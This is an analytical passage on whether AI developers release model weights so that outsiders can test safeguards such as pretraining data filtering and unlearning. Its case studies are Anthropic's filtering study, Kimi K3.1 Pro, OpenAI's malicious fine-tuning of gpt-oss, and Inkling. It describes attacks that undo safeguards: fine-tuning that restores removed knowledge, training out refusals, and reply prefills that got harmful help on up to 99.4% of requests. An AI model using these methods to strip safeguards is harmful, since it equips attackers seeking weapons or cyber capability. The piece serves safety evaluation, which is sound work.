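Some later papers made more careful claims from the start. O'Brien and colleagues gave their limit in both steps and tokens, and wrote that in absolute terms it was "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. They reasoned that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that attackers will need many more tokens against *DETER* than against filtering alone, not that attackers will fail. Others can check this claim, and it remains informative after a successful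 attack.

Outside tests have also influenced which techniques researchers build on. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking as a baseline because an outside comparison had ranked it highest for tamper resistance. They left out TAR, partly because it was expensive and delicate to train, and partly because two outside studies had found weaknesses in it. The most useful effect of releasing TAR may be that other groups could learn about its weaknesses without having to find them themselves.

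These examples don't establish a general trend. They come from a few papers whose authors know one another's work, and claims might have become more careful anyway as the field matured. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Careful claims seem to have spread more among researchers who study tampering than among the companies whose models people use.

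Nobody has compared the accuracy of claims backed by released weights with that of similar claims made without them. Counting known failures wouldn't settle the question, because most errors about unreleased models never come to light. Developers who release their models may also differ from those who don't, such as in confidence or care. A fair study would have one team attack both kinds of model with the same budget, under a confidentiality agreement where necessary, and measure how far each developer's figures were from its own. It would also record which developers had committed to release before running their tests, because only those developers could have taken more care in expectation of outside checks. So far, there is good evidence that releasing weights helps outsiders correct false claims, but little evidence that it makes developers' first claims more accurate.

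## Why developers withhold the weights

In August 2025, the same month *Deep Ignorance* was published, researchers at Anthropic published a similar study without releasing the models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. It reports that the resulting model knew less about these weapons and was otherwise about as capable.

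### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting dangerous documents. They had no labelled examples to test the methods on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering WMDP questions for the harmful text and ordinary science questions from MMLU for the harmless text. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from a written description of harmful content, but it cost too much to run on the whole pretraining corpus. They instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which did almost as well on the synthetic documents.

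They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of documents. At the filter setting they highlight, the WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on MMLU, code and prose didn't fall significantly. Because guessing scores 25%, they describe the drop as a 33% reduction:

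(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%. The same formula gives a 50% reduction for the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance*, though on a different set of questions.

The matched pairs make this a well-designed experiment, but outsiders can check very little of it. Anthropic released no weights, classifier or training data with its post. The post doesn't give the size of the models, the number of training tokens or the share of documents removed. Without the weights, nobody else can test whether the filtered model lost knowledge or only some test-taking habits. This gap is serious because such habits alone can lift a WMDP score well above chance.

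Outsiders also can't investigate an odd result. When Chen and colleagues added the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second step, the filter slightly raised the model's score on dangerous questions. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to compare classifiers.

The developers did not claim that the filtered model would resist tampering. They left that question to future work and suggested measuring how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or prompting could restore. An outside group with the weights could start those measurements in a day or two.

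The post gives no reason for keeping the models private. Developers and their critics have discussed several general reasons for withholding weights, and some fit these models much better than others do.

### Irreversible misuse

In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones. He argued that developers find it very difficult to add guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that they can't withdraw the weights after release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also calls release irreversible, although the company publishes the weights of its Inkling models.

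Developers have good reason to withhold a model's weights even when it passes every safety test, because pre-release tests cover only the attacks and tools that exist at the time. A model that gives attackers little help today may give them more when someone builds better software around it. A developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later, once defences have improved.

How much the risk of misuse matters depends on what attackers already have. Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab asked whether it would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Chen and colleagues' two models would probably pass that test easily. Meta's Llama 3 8B, available to download since 2024, scores about 70% on WMDP biology and 48% on chemistry. The question formats may differ, but an attacker would have little reason to prefer a model that scores 33.7%. Amodei himself calls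 open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The risk of misuse is therefore a weak reason to withhold Chen and colleagues' models, though it is a strong reason to withhold Anthropic's best ones.

Companies that sell access to closed models also have a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that they stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, and that critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture. This interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

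Amodei also disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. That claim appeared in an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei is right, but the tests of RMU and TAR support a narrower claim, that open weights make it easier to find out which safeguards don't work.

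### The danger of the untreated model

Outsiders need the untreated model to measure what a safety technique achieved. But if the technique removes a dangerous ability from a frontier model, the untreated version still has that ability, so publishing its weights would cause the harm the technique was meant to prevent.

Publishing only the treated model may not be much safer. If a company released a frontier model with a safeguard as easy to undo as RMU, it would in effect be releasing the untreated model too.

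Researchers can avoid this problem by using harmless stand-ins. O'Brien and colleagues explain that they could be fairly open about their data and results because WMDP covers a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When a technique modifies a finished model, researchers can also start from one that is already public, as was done for RMU, TAR and circuit breaking. But results from small models may not carry over to stronger ones. The most capable models most need outside testing of their safeguards, and their untreated versions are also the most dangerous to publish.

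GRAM, a newer method that Anthropic developed with the company AE Studio, might help with part of this. It trains a model to store each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate module that the developer can delete. A developer could publish the model without the module, and outsiders could then try to restore the knowledge. AE Studio reports that the removal withstood simulated attacks by its own researchers. An outside test would be useful because developers' own attacks have often proved too weak. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

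### Trade secrets and copying

Publishing weights reveals a model's architecture and lets competitors run, study and build on the model without paying. Companies worry about copying even when they keep the weights private. Amodei, for example, writes that distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's, takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A competitor with the weights would not need to distil, and the original developer could not detect the copying or close the competitor's account.

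O'Brien and colleagues add that private companies have competitive reasons to hide the details of pretraining, which makes research on filtering particularly hard to publish. A company that publishes such research may have to reveal what its training data contained, how it selected the data and what it filtered out.

The commercial argument is strongest for a company's best product. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists public weights for seven of eight leading AI companies, but four of the seven had published only models that were not their frontier ones. For the eighth, Anthropic, it instead lists employee-level access for one outside researcher. Anthropic does publish some research models, such as the 56 language models its AuditBench project released with hidden behaviours for others to find.

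A developer can also repeat an experiment on a model that contains no secrets. In one study, four teams of researchers investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* later rebuilt that model from Meta's public Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the result with its training data. Repeating an experiment on pretraining filters is harder, because the developer has to train a new model from scratch on data it is willing to describe. EleutherAI's pretraining contract cost $476,000, which is a lot for a university but very little for a leading AI company.

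Trade secrecy could explain why Anthropic withheld the models' weights and size. It is a less convincing reason for omitting the share of documents removed, because competitors would learn little from it and it would help readers judge how selective the filter was.

### Legal and reputational exposure

O'Brien and colleagues also cite copyright as a reason for companies' silence about pretraining. Anyone with a model's weights can test whether it has memorised particular books or articles, without usage limits or filters that block copied text. Copyright holders could use the results in court. A company's lawyers may therefore object to releasing even a small research model if it was trained on the same data as the company's products.

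Export law creates a different risk. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a US government directive of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. It was able to comply because it had kept the weights private. If they had been public, Anthropic could not have stopped anyone from using them.

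Researchers can reduce these legal risks by training on a public dataset and testing knowledge that no government restricts. A public dataset may still contain copyrighted text, but a model trained on it reveals nothing about a company's private data.

The risk to reputation is harder to avoid. A successful attack may produce headlines about the company's unsafe AI, even if the model was a small experiment. Someone could also retrain the model for a harmful purpose under a name that still identified the original developer. Clear labels and a narrow claim would help, since a developer who predicts that a safeguard will fail after 5,000 steps has little reason to be embarrassed when it does. But public testing can discourage bluffing only if failed claims cause some embarrassment. Of all the reasons for withholding weights, fear of refutation is the most closely linked to how good the safeguard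 is, and companies are unlikely to admit to it.

### The cost of supporting a release

A careful release takes work, because someone has to document the files, answer questions and correct mistakes, as TAR's developers did when they found contaminated training data. A matched frontier model would also be extremely expensive. Anthropic writes in its post on GRAM that the cost of training many separately filtered versions of a frontier model would be prohibitive.

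That is a good reason not to train a second frontier model, but Chen and colleagues had already trained both models in each pair. Hosting them would also have cost little. Che and colleagues' *LLM GAT* collection has 64 checkpoints from eight unlearning methods, each with 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the whole collection takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

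Staff time is a more serious obstacle for a small academic team, especially after the student who ran the experiments has left. But a team can publish a checkpoint without promising support. Even an undocumented model is more useful to a tester than none, as long as the team says which results came from it.

### Testing the model or the product

A hosted service can combine a model trained to refuse harmful requests with filters, monitoring and account bans. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 95% of the rest. Only 0.5% get through the full service, but 10% would get through in a test of the model alone. The developer could reasonably object that such a test exaggerates the danger of its product twentyfold.

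O'Brien and colleagues make a related argument that refusal training and input filters are plausibly effective only when people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Hossain and colleagues point out that some defences work during or after a customer's fine-tuning, so they require a company to control that process. Publishing the weights would not test such defences fairly.

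Whether the objection holds depends on the claim. If a company claims only that its service blocks harmful requests, outsiders should test the service. Chen and colleagues made a claim about what filtering did to the model itself and measured it without any of a hosted product's protections. Outsiders would need the same model to check their result. A hosted product's protections also disappear if someone steals the weights, so even a company that never plans to publish a model has reason to test how well the safeguards built into the model work alone.

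### Academic defences

University researchers usually have no product to protect, but it is hard to tell how often they withhold weights. The ten defences in TamperBench give a rough indication. Hossain and colleagues tested five of them (circuit breaking, CRL, LAT, ReFAT and TAR) using weights the developers had published. They tested the other five (Booster, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD and T-Vaccine) only on models they trained themselves.

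The second five may still have public weights. Hossain and colleagues also trained their own versions of CRL and TAR so that users could apply the defences to new models. The ten are a small selection of the dozens of defences that researchers have proposed.

When testers have to rebuild a defence, its supporters can more easily dispute the result. For example, CTRL's developers trained for 50 passes through the data, but Hossain and colleagues stopped at five because 50 made the model forget too much. Their rebuilt version of CTRL failed to stop their attacks. A supporter could blame the shorter training, and only a test of the developers' own checkpoint would resolve the dispute.

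Code is a better substitute for weights when training takes little compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* comes with public code for SGTM, and one of its main experiments removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Other groups can repeat that experiment far more easily than the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*.

### What silence reveals

A sceptic might argue that a developer with a strong safeguard would publish the weights to prove it, so a developer who withholds them must have a weak one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the general form of this argument in separate papers in 1981. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers.

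Suppose that safeguards vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and that observers give a silent developer the average score of everyone who stays silent. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The average among the rest is then 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developers with the worst safeguards stay silent, and observers can safely assume that a silent developer has poor safeguards.

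The argument requires disclosure to be free. Suppose instead that publishing costs a developer *c* points, whether through lost secrets, legal risk or staff time. If every developer below some score *t* stays silent, their average is *t*/2. A developer exactly at *t* gets *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, which gives the following results:

| Cost of publishing | Who publishes | Average quality of silent developers |
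|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone above 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Nobody | 50 |

If publishing the weights has a cost of 30, many developers with better than average safeguards stay silent. At 50 or more, even the best developer would lose by publishing, so outsiders learn nothing from silence. For a frontier model, the risk of misuse and the loss of trade secrets could easily make the cost that high.

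The argument also assumes that developers know how good their safeguards are. Chen and colleagues had not reported any fine-tuning attacks on their filtered models, so they may not have known whether the models would resist them. And it assumes that developers gain from proving how good their safeguards are. Most customers of a hosted service never handle the weights, so they have little reason to pay more for a model that resists tampering.

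The missing weights therefore don't show that Anthropic's filter is weak. No outsider has been able to attack the models, so the lack of a published break isn't evidence that the filter is strong either. The 33% reduction remains one team's measurement, and readers can give it about as much confidence as that team's other unreplicated results.

A decision not to release weights is more informative when the model is a small research model, because fewer of the reasons for withholding apply. If a university team adds a safeguard to a public model with 8 billion weights, the untreated version is already available, there are few trade secrets to lose and the release adds little risk of misuse. The team may still worry about embarrassment, the base model's licence or the time needed to support a release, or it may have published only the code because no reviewer asked for more. A missing checkpoint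 is therefore a mild reason to doubt the team's claims, and a stronger one if the team claims that the safeguard survives fine-tuning. Readers can ask for the checkpoint, and a refusal without explanation is a reason for more doubt.

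## Partial releases and substitutes for release

A developer who won't publish the full package of treated weights, untreated weights, code and test questions can publish part of it or offer outsiders a substitute. The table ranks five options by how much they let outsiders test, from most to least.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can test | What stays untestable |
|---|---|---|
| Treated weights without the untreated twin | Whether this model's safeguard survives any attack they can afford | How much the technique contributed |
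| A smaller pair of models, trained the same way with and without the technique | Whether the technique works at that size, and how it fails | Whether it works in the full-sized model |
| A pair of models that differ in a harmless stand-in subject | Whether the technique can keep out a whole subject | Whether it keeps out the dangerous one |
| Weights lent to vetted testers | The full-sized model, and perhaps its untreated twin | Anything the testers lack the time or permission to try |
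| The developer's own worst-case fine-tuning study | Whether the methods and reasoning are sound | Whether the results are correct |

Treated weights rank first because a claim that a safeguard survives modification is usually about one particular model, and outsiders need that model to refute the claim. A matched pair of small models, one with the technique applied and one without, gives cleaner evidence about the technique but weaker evidence about that particular model, and using a stand-in subject adds further uncertainty.

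Lent weights arguably deserve a higher ranking, because lending is the only safe way to let outsiders test the version of a dangerous frontier model without the safety technique. But only a few people get access, and the developer usually chooses them and sets the terms. Hosted fine-tuning is a weaker form of lending. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service, for example, lets customers fine-tune a model with their own data, loss functions and training loops while the company keeps the weights. Testers could run many fine-tuning attacks this way, but probably not attacks that change the weights directly, such as Rosati and colleagues' rescaling.

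The developer's own study comes last because outsiders have to take its results on trust. It may still include the strongest attack, since few outsiders can match a leading company's training methods or budget.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a filtered model without its twin

On 24 October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of its earlier open model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

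Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security content in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and post-training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot also measured the effect of the removal, which is unusual for a company launching a model.

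The company then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A checkpoint trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

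Maier welcomes the comparison but considers the effect modest. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, yet the released model still solves four tasks in five. Allowing three attempts also makes the difference less important in practice. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the two scores would imply success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. A fourth attempt would then bring the released model to

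1 − (1 − 0.425)⁴ = 89%

which is almost the unfiltered score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so an extra attempt would help less than this, but an attacker working on a downloaded copy can make as many attempts as they can pay for.

The difference may also be partly due to chance. Maier doesn't report the number of tasks. If each score is the share of tasks solved, the smallest test that could produce both scores has 21 tasks, of which the unfiltered checkpoint solved 19 and the released model 17. A gap of two tasks could easily be chance, though chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same scores on 200 tasks.

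Moonshot does not appear to have published the unfiltered checkpoint, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Kimi K3 is available, but comparing it with the released K3.1 Pro would misleadingly suggest that filtering made the model better at writing exploits. K3.1 Pro is much better at this than K3 because its extra post-training raised its ability by more than the filtering lowered it.

Maier's account of the launch post mentions no test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability, but there are reasons to expect it would. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it presumably keeps what K3 learned about security in pretraining. Writing exploits also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved, and Marosi and Antal found that a withheld skill is easier to restore when related skills are strong.

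### What outsiders found in K3.1 Pro

Outside groups soon tested the model, but not this claim. On 9 November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported results from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the start of its reply. These results show how weak the model's refusals are but provide little evidence about the filtering.

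The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured ability more directly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges and that neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and no open-weight model had matched it before.

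According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The AISI result is roughly consistent with this, since Mythos 5 was about four months old when K3.1 Pro came out, although AISI found the two models "comparable" and did not say K3.1 Pro was behind. Even a model that is behind can give attackers something new because, as AISI notes, its abilities come without the protections of a closed model.

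Neither outside test can show what the filtering achieved, because both groups had only the filtered model. The groups also can't easily determine whether fine-tuning would restore the ability. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and K3.1 Pro is similar in size. A tester would need about 40 Nvidia H200 processors just to hold the model and more to train it, so public weights for a model this large mainly help well-funded testers.

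Moonshot could make the claim testable without publishing the unfiltered checkpoint. It could score both versions on a public benchmark such as ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. According to NIST, which used it on Kimi K3, ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and gives credit for each stage of progress towards a working exploit. Moonshot could then claim that fine-tuning within a stated budget will close no more than half of the gap between the two scores. An institute such as AISI could borrow the unfiltered checkpoint to confirm its score. Moonshot could also train and publish two much smaller models, one with the security data and one without, which university groups could afford to attack.

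### gpt-oss: a developer attacks its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it with the kind of fine-tuning attack that seems to be missing for K3.1 Pro. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods and giving the models a web browser.

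The comparison models were three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy for models that can give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
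|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek |
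| Hacking challenges at professional level | Worse | Not compared |

Cybersecurity training made little difference. In simulated networks, o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored zero unless given hints. Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add only slightly to the biological abilities of open models.

The researchers did not fine-tune the three open models used for comparison, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But it may also have looked safer than it was because their training sets were small, their software tools were basic, and they did not try putting the filtered documents back. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so an attacker might get much of the benefit for far less than a million dollars.

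### OpenAI's evidence on filtering

OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data. It reused its GPT-4o filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and roughly halved the amount of text taken from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that scores about the same on general tests but was trained on the full amount of biology text. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect.

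This is probably the result Casper and colleagues had in mind when they described filtering as ineffective in gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about filtering in general. Halving a dataset leaves a model far more to learn from than the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* did. The two OpenAI models are also not a matched pair, and comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filter.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may be encouraging, since an attacker might gain little from further pretraining on biology text. That follows for more of the kind of text that OpenAI cut by half, but not for the documents that the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues list adding those documents back as a possible way to make the model more capable.

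### What OpenAI's reviewers saw

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but kept the maliciously fine-tuned versions private because they were built to be dangerous. Outside reviewers had to judge the study mainly from documents. According to METR, OpenAI first gave them an early draft, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini, the model behind its preliminary results. The reviewers also met the researchers. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

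The review improved the study. The test on published lab protocols had been overestimating performance, and OpenAI corrected it and rescored all the models. But the terms limited what METR could learn and report. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, although METR writes that its conclusions did not change. OpenAI also told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but would not disclose them. Without them, outsiders can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came to a threshold or what result would have stopped the release.

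Since gpt-oss-120b is public, OpenAI could make its worst-case estimate testable by adding a limit, for example by claiming that no attacker spending up to a million dollars on fine-tuning will raise the model's score on the published lab protocols above 54%, OpenAI's benchmark for a strong human expert. OpenAI would also have to publish its modified questions and grading instructions. A claim about the filter would need a matched pair of models, which could be much smaller than gpt-oss, and the share of documents the filter removed.

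### Inkling: outside testers before release

Thinking Machines Lab, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights are on Hugging Face. The company had tested Inkling and a smaller version itself and had run a fine-tuning study to bring out their worst-case abilities. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling:

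- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

This gave Inkling broader outside scrutiny before release than METR's review of OpenAI's methods could provide. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already pose.

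Thinking Machines Lab doesn't present Inkling as evidence for any technique that removes dangerous knowledge, so outsiders have no filtering claim to test. It cites *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's filtering study as promising, but describes reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation as "an active research question rather than an established solution", which is a fair reading of the evidence. If the company later makes a filtering claim, the smaller Inkling would be a sensible size for a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models.

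The claim about added risk is easier to test than a claim about filtering, because it doesn't require an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. It compares Inkling with other companies' open models, which anyone can also download. To make the claim precise, Thinking Machines Lab would have to name the models, the tests, the fine-tuning budget and the margin that would count as material. For example, it might claim that after identical fine-tuning, Inkling will score no more than three points above the best of five named models on a given biology test. An outside group could then fine-tune and test all six models in the same way, which would also avoid the uneven comparison in OpenAI's study.

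Even if that claim held, it would cover only one release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. Thinking Machines Lab likewise thinks it isn't enough for a model to avoid advancing the frontier of dangerous capabilities. A developer can guard against this gradual increase by also setting a fixed limit, such as a score the model must stay below after fine-tuning, however capable competing models have become.
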